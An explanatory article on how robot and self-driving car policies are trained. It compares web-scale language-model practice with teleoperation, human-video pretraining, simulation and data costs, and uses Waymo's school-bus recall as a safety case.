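# Why robots and self-driving cars need different training data from language and image models

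## How robots and self-driving cars are trained, and why their data may need different handling

Robot learning and learned driving are branches of machine learning in which a neural network controls a machine that moves among people and objects. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers used to write most of a robot's behaviour by hand, but many now train it with methods that first succeeded in image generators and the language models behind chatbots. Those models learned from text and pictures that people had already put on the web, whereas a robot or a car has to learn from records of sensing and moving. Researchers disagree about how much this difference should change the way they gather data and test the trained networks.

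A household robot clearing a table after dinner has to tell plates from rubbish, grip both, and put each where it belongs. When a driverless taxi comes up to a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, it has to wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back in. The robot's mistakes usually break a plate at worst, but the taxi could kill a child if it fails to wait.

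### Learning from the web

Language models begin with pretraining, a long first stage on broad data. Developers show the model part of a passage and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, the passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply it, and one passage yields many examples. Models that handle pictures learn from images with captions. *DynamicVLA* (2026), a paper on a robot model, reports a first training stage that used 150 million image-caption pairs and no robot data.

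Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen data, such as answers that people have written or ranked, to turn a general predictor into a system that does what its users want.

### Training a robot arm

Roboticists call the network that controls a robot its policy. It turns what the robot senses into what it does next. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that does jobs such as clearing tables, putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. At each step the policy receives two or three camera images, an instruction in words and the angles of the robot's joints. It outputs the next 50 motor commands, which cover one second of motion at the top rate of 50 a second.

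Such policies mostly learn by behaviour cloning, which means reproducing the actions in recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation: a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. The command that goes with each moment of sensor data is its action label. For a later model, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the goal of training as

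$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next stretch of actions, $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. In words: adjust $\theta$ until the policy $\pi$ gives the highest average (log) probability to what the demonstrators did. This is next-token prediction with motor commands in place of words.

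Both of these are vision-language-action models. Their developers start with a network pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions, so that what it learned about napkins and plates carries over to the robot. They also borrow the two stages, pretraining and post-training. For π0, pretraining covered 68 tasks on seven robots with different embodiments (the particular body, sensors and joints of a machine), together with public datasets. Post-training then used as little as 5 hours of clean demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues keep the messier pretraining data because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them never learns to recover from one.

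Reinforcement learning instead has the policy attempt the task and gives the outcome a score, called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real robots, which practised jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso while people marked the outcome of each attempt and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. The policy had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which matters because a robot that begins with random motions may never succeed and so never earn a reward. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot needed 50 hours of training to learn hammering from hand-tuned rewards, but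 about six hours when it also had 25 human demonstrations.

### Training a self-driving car

A car's policy has fewer outputs than a robot arm's, mainly steering, braking and acceleration. Its action labels are also easier to collect, since any car with the right sensors can record them while a person drives. Slides from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show a model that takes in camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and outputs driving actions along with predictions of what other road users will do. Waymo also uses a web-trained model to interpret scenes far outside the system's ordinary training data, but finds such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone, so a faster system does the moment-to-moment driving (Waymo, 2026). The company also trains in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes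 a closed-loop simulator, in which the policy's actions affect what happens next, and a separate "Critic" that evaluates the driving.

People use "self-driving" for two different products. With driver assistance, software steers and brakes while a person at the wheel watches the road and must take over when it errs. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US accident investigator NTSB, gives the usual definition, in which a "Level 4" system handles all of the driving without human intervention, but only within specific areas or conditions. These limits are called its operational design domain, and a developer can narrow them. When Waymo recalled software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, it restricted freeway driving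 until a fix was ready, according to the notice from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

Any taxi that works city streets must handle school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA for an earlier recall, traced a fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus then computed that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software on 3,067 vehicles and reported no collisions. The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, but the new predictions interacted badly with an existing feature meant to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, so a simple shortage of school bus pictures may not explain the fault.

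### What web-scale practice takes for granted

The methods used to build large language models require four conditions: the data already exist, the model does not affect how they are collected, errors in training or testing harm nobody, and good average performance is enough.

Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text for training language models, and finds no comparable public stock of data for robots. The text also existed before the models did, so even weak models could train on it. Robot companies hope that robots will one day gather data while they work, but Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics start-up Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI: a robot has to do some useful work before anyone will deploy it, and reaching that level already takes a lot of data.

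A robot's wrong move can have physical consequences, such as a dropped glass, while a language model that predicts the wrong word in training only produces an error value for the optimiser. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that physical AI offers no "reload or refresh". The observation holds even though Waymo has a commercial interest in making it, as its rivals are looking for quicker ways to get self-driving cars on the road.

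Average scores suit some physical tasks. In the π0 experiments, the score for table-clearing was the fraction of objects that ended up in the right bin, averaged over ten trials, which is a sensible measure for a robot handling dishes. But no city would want a taxi that waited correctly for only 99 of every 100 school buses, even though it would score 99% on the same kind of scale.

Robots and self-driving cars differ most sharply from web-trained models in pretraining. Language-model developers also pay experts to write and grade material for post-training, and reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts produces data that depend on the model. When a language model acts as an agent, running code or sending messages, its mistakes can do harm outside the conversation, and an average score gives little information about the worst of them. Robots and cars differ from web-trained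 models in degree on these points.

### The claim as an argument

The case for different data practices comes down to six premises.

1. Web data lack the actions that a policy has to output.
2. Recordings of physical actions are costly to make.
3. What a machine meets depends on what it does.
4. Simulation reproduces the physical world imperfectly.
5. Dangerous events are rare in ordinary operation.
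6. Releasing a machine among people requires evidence about rare harm.

Therefore developers of robots and self-driving cars have to collect, choose and test with data in ways that web-scale practice does not provide.

Online videos lack motor commands, but this means robots need different training data only if those commands are hard to reconstruct from the videos and general knowledge cannot replace skill at moving. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, argues that web-scale data supports perception and reasoning but provides no information about physical contact or the consequences of actions. Yet a policy may need only a small share of its data to come from the kind of work it will do. In the first training phase of π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, and the robot still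 cleaned kitchens it had never seen. Many of those examples came from other robots, however, so the figure does not show that web data is enough. Video of people may supply some of what is missing. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on such video alongside robot recordings that include failures.

The cost of robot data matters only in relation to how much data is needed. Teleoperation is expensive because it ties up a robot and a person for every hour of data, but if 5 hours suffice for a new task, a company can pay for them. The premise therefore holds only if developers need far more data than they can afford and the price stays high. Handheld devices may lower the price because they record a person's motions without a robot; *AIRoA-0* (2026) describes a model that learns from such recordings. The premise needs separate support for cars, because ordinary driving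 supplies action labels as a by-product.

That a machine's behaviour shapes what it meets is true of anything that acts. Amin and colleagues write the probability of a whole run $\tau$ of observations and actions as

$$\rho_\pi(\tau)=p(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)$$

and the policy $\pi$ sits inside the product, so a different policy leads to different situations. If the robot nudges a cup towards the table's edge, its next camera image shows a cup at the edge, which the demonstrations may never have contained. Such a difference between training and use is a distribution shift. For the premise to bear on data practice, these shifts have to be large enough to spoil performance, typically through small errors that compound, and ordinary demonstrations have to contain too few recoveries to correct them. Language models read back their own output as they write,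 so they are not wholly free of the problem.

The argument depends on a simulation gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in reality, that affects the skills in question and that developers can neither close nor measure. Whether such a gap exists varies by task. Humanoid robots commonly learn to walk in simulation and then walk on real floors, whereas cloth, food and tight-fitting parts remain hard to simulate well. For driving, Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles in virtual worlds. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the rival company Waabi claims a 99.7% "realism score" by its own method, and its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism first. A faithful enough simulator would supply action labels cheaply, let the policy train on the results of its own actions,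 and stage as many dangerous situations as developers wanted, which would undercut most of the rest of the argument.

How rare a safety-critical event is (a crash, a near miss or another situation where a wrong action could cause harm) depends on whether one counts per car or across a fleet. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the school-bus fault between late September and mid-November 2025, across roughly 3,000 vehicles. That is more than one a week for the company, though almost never for any single car, and not every violation draws a citation. The argument for handling this data differently therefore depends on dangers that are rare even across a fleet, and that developers cannot stage on a test track or infer from milder cases. A household robot's dangers, such as a knife under a napkin or a toddler's hand on the table, may be easier to stage, though no fleet of such robots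 yet accumulates these events the way taxi fleets do.

The demand for evidence about rare harm is partly a judgement about what society should accept. It is strong for a driverless taxi, weaker for driver assistance with an attentive person at the wheel, and weaker still for a slow, weak arm that could not hurt anyone badly. The premise also depends on average results being a poor guide to rare ones, and the school bus cases suggest how poor they can be. Waymo validated its fix before completing the rollout in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. At least one of the later cases also had a human cause. According to the NTSB's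 preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up pupils.

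## Recordings of actions: what physical data must contain that web data lack

The first premise, that web data lack the actions a policy has to output, depends on what a recording of actions contains. Written out, an action-labelled recording is a sequence of pairs

$$(o_1,a_1),\,(o_2,a_2),\,\dots,\,(o_T,a_T)$$

together with an instruction $\ell$, such as "put the mug on the shelf". As before, $o_t$ is what the machine sensed at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the command it carried out next. The two need a common clock, and the command has to be in units that the machine can execute again. A film of a person putting away a mug supplies part of $o_t$ and none of $a_t$.

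### One second of a robot episode

A teleoperated robot with two arms, each with six joints and a two-finger gripper, might receive 50 commands a second as it picks up a mug. In each second, three cameras running at 30 frames a second produce 90 images. The computer also stores 14 measured positions (twelve joints and two grippers) 50 times, which makes 700 numbers, and another 700 for the positions the operator commanded. A force sensor in the wrist or touch pads on the fingers would add more channels, but few robots have them, and Ye and colleagues count touch among the signals that remain scarce in robot datasets.

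Recordings need both the measured and commanded positions because the two can differ when the robot touches something. Suppose the operator commands the gripper to close to 6 cm around a mug that is 8 cm wide. The fingers stop at 8 cm while the motor keeps pushing them inward, so the difference between the two positions roughly indicates how hard the robot squeezed. A video of the same moment shows the fingers touching the mug but not how hard they squeeze it.

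Timing errors can spoil a recording even when every measurement in it is correct. A gripper moving at 50 cm a second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second. If images reach the computer a tenth of a second late and nobody corrects for the delay, the label "close now" is paired with a picture that shows the gripper 5 cm short of where it should close. When Ye and colleagues converted 10,208 hours of robot recordings (some of them simulated) into one format, they searched for sudden jumps, extreme values, joint angles that did not match the recorded position of the hand, and commands that did not match the robot's measured state. Based on these and some basic validity checks, they marked 135 hours, or about 1.3%, for exclusion.

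### What training does with the label

Behaviour cloning, as the earlier formula showed, raises $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)$ for each recorded action. In the simplest case the policy outputs one best guess, $\mu_\theta(o_t,\ell)$, and treats errors around it as a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$. Then

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)=-\frac{\lVert a_t-\mu_\theta(o_t,\ell)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

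and raising the log-probability means shrinking the squared distance between the guess and the recorded command. Without $a_t$ there is no distance to shrink.

Predicting a single best action fails when people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around the left of a vase and half around the right, the prediction with the smallest average error sends the hand straight into the vase. Many recent policies therefore use flow matching. During training, the computer mixes random noise into the recorded action, and the network learns which way to push the noisy version to recover the original. In use, the network starts from pure noise, and different starting noise can produce a reach to the left or to the right.

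Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *SiMDex*, train a robot with two arms and two many-fingered hands in this way, on robot recordings and human video together. Their loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\sum_{h,d} m_{h,d}\,(\hat u_{h,d}-u_{h,d})^2}{\sum_{h,d} m_{h,d}}$$

where $h$ counts future time steps, $d$ counts the dimensions of the action, $\hat u$ is the push that the network predicts and $u$ is the correct one. The mask $m$ is 1 where the recording has a label and 0 where it has none. A robot recording fills all 88 dimensions. Human video fills 42 of them, for the motion of the wrists and the positions of the fingertips. The other 46 are commands to the joints of the robot's arms and hands, which have no human counterpart, so the mask drops them from the sum.

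### One second of a driving log

Each second of a driving log contains perhaps 10 to 30 images from each camera, around ten sweeps from a spinning lidar, and readings of speed, steering angle and pedal positions from the car's internal network. Satellite positioning and motion sensors record where the car is and which way it points. Developers can use the steering and pedal readings as the action label, or they can use the path the car followed over the next few seconds, which is also in the log.

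Ordinary driving produces these labels as a by-product, and they come from the same kind of body that the policy will control. Everyday manipulation doesn't produce such labels, because people do tasks like loading dishwashers with their hands, whose movements aren't recorded. They steer a robot arm to do these tasks only when someone wants the data.

Driving labels require some spending on sensors and storage, and much of what drivers do is not worth copying. A driver who passes a stopped school bus produces a label as complete as that of a driver who waits, and behaviour cloning will make the model more likely to do both unless someone removes the first driver's recording.

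Even ordinary web video is more useful for learning to drive than for learning to manipulate objects. A dashboard camera moves with the car, so software can recover the shape of the car's path from how the scene shifts between frames. With a single camera, the distances remain uncertain without a known length for scale. The web's shortage of action labels is therefore mainly a problem for robots with hands.

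### Why cars share data more easily than hands do

Nearly all cars steer by turning their front wheels. At ordinary speeds, where the tyres hardly slip, the front-wheel angle $\delta$ that a bend requires follows from the distance $L$ between the axles and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path (one divided by the radius of the bend):

$$\tan\delta = L\kappa$$

On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car with axles 2.7 metres apart needs a front-wheel angle of 7.7 degrees, and a van with axles 3.7 metres apart needs 10.5. A developer can store the path and compute each vehicle's steering from the distance between its axles. This calculation does not account for differences in braking distance, trailer swing or sensor data. A camera on a van's roof takes different pictures from one behind a car's windscreen, so a new vehicle still needs some data of its own.

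No such formula exists for hands. A simple gripper opens and closes with one number, whereas the robot trained in *SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 63 controllable joints, 22 of them in each hand. A grip that is secure with five jointed fingers may be impossible with two flat ones, because the fingers touch the object in different places and the force they need depends on their shape and friction. Researchers use the term "embodiment gap" for this mismatch between the body in a recording and the body that has to act.

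The gap also exists between robots. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested released robot models on a simulated two-armed robot without training them for it. They had no compatible way to map three of the models' outputs to that robot's controls. The best of the others succeeded in 4.7% of trials, and π0.5, which had cleaned unfamiliar kitchens on its own hardware, succeeded in 1.06%. Their own model reached 11.5% after training on data from several other robots, but it also received a picture of the finished task, so the results are not fully comparable.

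### The ladder of data sources

Ye and colleagues rank sources of robot data by how directly they support a physical robot and how easily people can gather more. Their ranking includes simulated trajectories, which have exact labels but only approximate physics. Recordings of real events range from teleoperation, through handheld grippers and first-person video, down to ordinary web video.

Actions recorded by teleoperation don't need to be converted for a different body, since the robot that made the recording can execute them again. But teleoperation is hard to scale, because it requires paying for a robot and an operator, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Most of these recordings also lack direct measurements of force.

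A handheld gripper lets people record actions using a robot's fingers without the rest of the robot. The best-known design is UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface). A person performs the task with a trigger-operated, two-finger gripper while a wide-angle camera mounted on it films the scene. Software works out how the gripper moved by tracking fixed features of the room from frame to frame and combining them with motion-sensor readings. Markers on the fingers show how far they are open. Engineers then put matching fingers and the same kind of camera on a robot arm, so that the policy receives much the same view as in training. The policy outputs movements relative to the gripper's current position, and a calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that produce those movements.

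The missing arm matters in that calculation because the robot may be unable to reach a position that was easy for a person, or may reach it only in a pose where its elbow would hit the table. UMI recordings contain no joint readings that would reveal this problem. The basic device also does not record how hard the gripper presses, although the person can feel it. However, these devices allow people to collect data outside the laboratory. Xiaomi Robotics pretrained its model *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from such devices.

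First-person video, which researchers call egocentric, needs only a camera on a person's head. Ma and colleagues' *Open-HumanWAM* shows how this becomes robot data. Hand-tracking software estimates the position and orientation of each wrist, which the robot will treat as the position and orientation of its gripper. The distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger becomes the gripper's opening $g$:

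$$g=\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{d-d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}}-d_{\text{closed}}}\right)\right)$$

Each hand yields eight numbers: three for position, four for orientation and one for opening. If the fingertips are 1 cm apart when the hand is closed and 11 cm apart when it is open, a 6 cm gap corresponds to a half-open gripper. The eight numbers leave out force and all other finger movements. Depth is often an estimate, because many of the videos come from a single ordinary camera.

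The conversion also discards much of the material. The team started with 104,289 hours, removed clips with hidden hands, implausible jumps or long idle stretches, and selected 50,000 hours from the rest. The sources also used different conventions for which way the axes of a wrist or a camera point. On 1,000 hours of mixed video, converting everything to one convention raised later success in simulated scenes with new backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%.

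Cameras are also part of the embodiment. Robots often have a camera on each wrist, which most people who film themselves do not wear. When the team added wrist cameras only at the robot stage, the success rate with new backgrounds fell from 46% to 33 or 34% in one version of the model, and by much less in another.

Ordinary web video ranks last among these sources. Much of it shows people from across the room, cuts from shot to shot, or leaves the hands out of the frame, so software often cannot recover people's motion. A policy can still learn from it how things look and what tends to happen next, and many policies now start from a video generator. This source overlaps with the previous one, because much of the first-person video in these experiments also came from the web.

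### Whether the reconstructed labels matter

Hand motion recovered from video is rough, but adding it to the video can still improve a model. *Open-HumanWAM* tested this by pretraining models on the same 1,000 hours of video, with hand-motion labels for none, about half or all of it, and then training each on the same robot demonstrations. On RoboTwin, a simulated set of 50 two-armed tabletop tasks, labels for half the video raised success with new backgrounds from 13.0% to 34.8% at the same point in pretraining. In scenes with random clutter, lighting and table height, success rose from 3.6% to 16.3%. Longer pretraining on unlabelled video barely helped. For this kind of model, video without actions leaves out something important.

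Jin and colleagues make unlabelled video more useful by having a network generate the labels. The network receives two frames a short time apart and compresses the change between them into a short code, called a latent action. A second network has to reconstruct the later frame from this code, so the code has to describe what changed. Without further constraints, it often describes the wrong thing, such as the background, so the researchers added two. A decoder must also be able to reproduce the recorded motor commands from the codes for robot clips, and codes for human clips must be close to those for robot clips with a similar description, such as "grasp the cup".

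On the real robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 72.5% of trials over four tasks, including assembling gears and pouring with two hands. The same architecture without latent actions, and so without human video, succeeded in 27.5%. With the same robot demonstrations, using all the human videos of a task instead of a tenth of them raised success from 53.75% to 72.5%. But the policy also trained on 888 hours of teleoperation, plus between 2 and 9 hours for each task. The human video needs no labels only because the robot recordings link the codes to robot actions.

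### Human video against robot data

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether human video or robot data is better for pretraining. They built two 5,000-hour datasets. One was first-person video from HumanNet, a collection drawn from the web, with estimated hand motion as action labels. The other was teleoperated recordings from several kinds of robot, with exact action labels. They pretrained the same world-action model on each dataset. A world-action model is a network that predicts future video frames and actions together, and this one started from Wan 2.2, an open video generator.

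Both versions then received identical post-training on 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks. In an open-loop test, in which no robot moves, the researchers measured how far the predicted actions were from recorded ones. They used held-out recordings of those 15 "seen" tasks and recordings of 25 "unseen" tasks that post-training had left out. They also ran three tasks on a real two-armed robot: placing a cup on a coaster, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping.

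| Result after post-training | Human video, 5,000 hours | Robot data, 5,000 hours | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error, 15 seen tasks | 0.0067 | 0.0071 | about 0.010 |
| Action error, 25 unseen tasks | 0.0204 | 0.0254 | about 0.027 |
| Real robot, familiar objects | 92.5% success | not reported | 40.0% success |
| Real robot, new objects | 90.0% success | not reported | 0% success |

The errors in the last column are calculated from the percentage reductions that *HumanScale* reports. The paper's summary gives a 24% lower error and success rates 52.5% and 90% higher, and the table shows that all three figures are measured against the model with neither kind of pretraining. The summary's phrase "with the same amount of pretraining data" wrongly suggests a comparison with robot data. The 24% reduction is for unseen tasks. Compared with the model pretrained on robot data, the error was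 about 20% lower on unseen tasks and 6% lower on seen ones. The success figures are differences in percentage points, from 40% to 92.5% and from 0% to 90%. *HumanScale* includes no real-robot trial of the model pretrained on robot data and does not give the number of trials behind the percentages.

Its results on real hardware therefore support a narrower conclusion. A policy trained on general video and 100 demonstrations per task failed completely on new objects, and first-person video with hand labels eliminated most of those failures.

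The amount of human video mattered in a regular way. Between 100 and 5,000 hours, the error followed

$$\mathcal L = a - b\ln D$$

where $D$ is the number of pretraining hours. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.86 on seen tasks and 0.94 on unseen ones, where 1 would be perfect. Under such a law every doubling of the data removes the same amount of error, which on unseen tasks was roughly 0.0005, or between 2 and 3% of what remained at 5,000 hours. More robot data also helped on seen tasks. On unseen tasks it made no consistent difference, and the error stayed near 0.025 at every scale.

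*Open-HumanWAM*, from largely the same team, makes the missing comparison of task success, though only in simulation. It compares a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video with one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data, both then trained on the same robot demonstrations. With new backgrounds, the human-video model succeeded in 52.3% of trials and the robot-data model in 45.6%. In fully randomised scenes, the rates were 27.6% and 22.4%. Even 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data. At 100 hours, robot data did slightly better in the unfamiliar scenes, so the advantage of human video appears only with more data.

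Neither experiment shows that a human movement teaches a robot more than a robot movement does. Both compared equal hours of human and robot data, but people work faster than teleoperated arms, so 100 hours of human video in *HumanScale* held about 45,000 separate trajectories, and 100 hours of robot data about 8,000. The human video also covered far more places and objects, while most of the robot data came from laboratories. Matching by hours is sensible for a company deciding how to spend its next thousand hours, but a robot collection as varied as the human one might have done as well or better.

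### What is left of the premise

Web video contains no motor commands, but this is a weaker reason than it first looks for thinking that robots need a wholly different kind of pretraining data. Software recovered enough hand motion from video, much of it from the web, to give a better starting point for training than exact robot labels did. The web still lacks the commands for a particular body, and in both of these experiments robot demonstrations supplied them afterwards. Ma and colleagues write in *Open-HumanWAM* that a model pretrained only on human video "cannot be deployed directly".

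This last step may become very small, which would weaken the case that robots need special data. The evidence for this is good. In the RoboTwin tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 5 robot demonstrations per task did better than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video. On a real robot with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, adding human video raised success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions. With a different tablecloth or different lighting, it raised success from 1 in 40 trials to 27 in 40. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a model that adapted to a new robot body with 30 minutes of "play" data.

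Lin and colleagues found that the choice of human video also matters. From about 32 million samples, they picked the 1.5 million whose hand positions, motions and descriptions were most like their robot demonstrations. The success rate on three tasks was 61.7%, compared with 47.7% with an equal amount of human video chosen at random. The robot demonstrations therefore also determined which human video went into the training data.

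Some researchers claim to have trained robots without any robot data. Robot papers often call such results "zero-shot", a term with several meanings. According to the review *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), EgoZero reached 70% success over seven tasks with no robot data, after a person wearing camera glasses had recorded 20 minutes of each task. The system describes the scene in the same terms whether a hand or a gripper is acting. *EgoEngine* (2026) reports what its developers believe is the first policy for a many-fingered hand learned from first-person video with no real-robot demonstrations. Their software replaces the person in each video with a robot and computes a motion that the robot can carry out. EgoZero still needs people to demonstrate each task for it, and both systems rely on engineers' knowledge of the robot's geometry to produce commands.

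The largest claim comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), which announced a model trained on more than a million hours of human video and said that robot performance improved predictably with every added hour. According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company tested the model on 39 tasks before training it on any robot data, and every score rose with the amount of video. *Open-HumanWAM* describes this as a test of action prediction, which is less demanding than finishing a task. The newsletter also reports results on a separate set of 14 tasks, reaching 53% at a million hours, but these come from a version that was post-trained on robot data.

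Scores are lower in stricter trials, where a real robot attempts tasks that nobody has demonstrated for it. Ma and colleagues tested 20 such tasks in *Open-HumanWAM*, giving the robot a picture of the desired result and ten attempts at each task. A model trained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded in 20.0% of attempts, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised that to 30.5%. Because human clips then made up about three-quarters of the training mixture, the team also tried giving robot and human samples equal weight. Success rose from 19% to 27% on the harder half of the tasks but fell from 42% to 31% on the easier half. Some of this change is probably chance, given so few attempts per task. No version of the model succeeded in plugging a cable into a power strip.

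## What physical data costs and how much of it exists

Someone had to record the 14,600 hours of robot data in that last experiment. Each hour of teleoperation requires a robot, an operator, staff to reset the scene, a furnished room, repairs and someone to check the recording. Recording twice as many hours costs a company nearly twice as much, whereas copying more web text costs almost nothing.

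The cost $c$ of one usable hour is roughly

$$c=\frac{w+r+s}{y}$$

where $w$ is the staff's pay for an hour of operation, $r$ is the price and repair of the robot spread over its working hours, $s$ is the space and support, and $y$ is the fraction of the time that produces usable data. That fraction can be low. In The Economist's *China is spending big on training thousands of expensive but dim humanoid robots*, a robot that pours coffee for eight hours yields three hours of useful data, mostly because engineers do not want it to learn from the errors in the rest. At that yield, every yuan of running costs adds 2.67 yuan to the price of a usable hour. Corey Chan of the bank HSBC puts the cost of this kind of training at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, or about $75 to $105.

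### The 100,000-year estimate

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known measure of the shortage. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots. He starts by estimating that a person would need something like 100,000 years to read or view the training data of large vision-language models.

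For the conversion he refers to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, but an ordinary reading speed gives a similar result. At 250 words a minute, and three-quarters of a word per token, a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 175 million in a year without sleep. Then

$$\frac{17.5\ \text{trillion tokens}}{175\ \text{million tokens per year}}=100{,}000\ \text{years}$$

and 17.5 trillion tokens is about 6% of the accessible text in Epoch AI's estimate. Images hardly change the total. If a person looks at each one for a second, a billion images take 32 years.

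Goldberg compares this with the largest robot dataset reported at the time, which held about one year of recordings. Many robots and operators working in parallel collected it in under a year. At a rate of one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

The last step depends on a constant rate of collection. If output doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. Collection has grown quickly since August 2025. A year of continuous recording is 8,766 hours, so the 100,000 hours used to train Xiaomi's model come to about 11 years, and the million hours Dyna Robotics announced come to 114. Neither collection meets Goldberg's standard, because he counts only video combined with a robot's own motion commands, and these collections contain handheld-gripper recordings and human video.

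Estimates of how much real-robot data exists are all industry guesses. In The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*, Yao Maoqing of the robot maker AgiBot estimates that several hundred thousand usable hours exist worldwide. In SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation, the analyst Poe Zhao puts the sector's total at roughly 500,000 hours. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, gives the same number for China alone. These estimates may share a common origin, so their agreement is weak evidence. Little of the data is public. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI.

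| Data | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest open robot dataset | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Usable real-robot data, industry guess | about 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna Robotics, human video | over 1 million | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for web-trained models | 877 million | 100,000 |

By these numbers, the gap for real-robot data has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750 in just over a year.

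The comparison assumes that an hour of reading is as useful for training as an hour of acting, and there is no good reason to think it is. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words. An hour of teleoperation at 50 commands a second produces 180,000 commands, but each is nearly identical to the one before, and the operator may spend the whole hour repeating one task, such as pouring a cup of coffee. Hours of physical data also differ from each other. In *HumanScale*, the human video contained over five times as many separate movements per hour as the robot recordings. Nor does a robot need as many hours of data as a language model, since its developers can start from a network already trained on text.

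Goldberg also counted some 35,000 years of video on YouTube but set it aside because software cannot recover precise finger and object motion from it. The experiments with reconstructed hand motion weaken that objection for pretraining, but not for the final stage of training on a particular robot.

Guesses about how many hours of data a capable robot would need vary enormously. Zhang cites a securities firm's minimum of 10 million hours, and Zhao cites an industry figure of 100 million. An executive at Micro1, which sells home video to robot developers, told CNN "probably billions". The co-founder of a simulation company suggested hundreds of millions "or even trillions". The highest numbers come from people who sell data or the means of making it, and the news reports give no calculation for any of them.

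### One data centre in numbers

China has built dozens of sites where people steer robots through staged kitchens, shops and factory lines. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, which cost 200 million yuan ($29 million) and had 46 robots in March 2026. Zhang Jia, a programme manager, oversaw 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts and said they produced about 100 usable hours of data a day.

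If all 70 trainers work eight hours a day, they put in 560 hours to produce 100 usable hours of data, or 5.6 hours of labour per usable hour. This excludes the work of employees who watch the footage and label every few seconds of it with phrases such as "extend arm". At 100 usable hours a day and 250 working days a year, collecting 100,000 hours would take four years, and a million hours would take 40.

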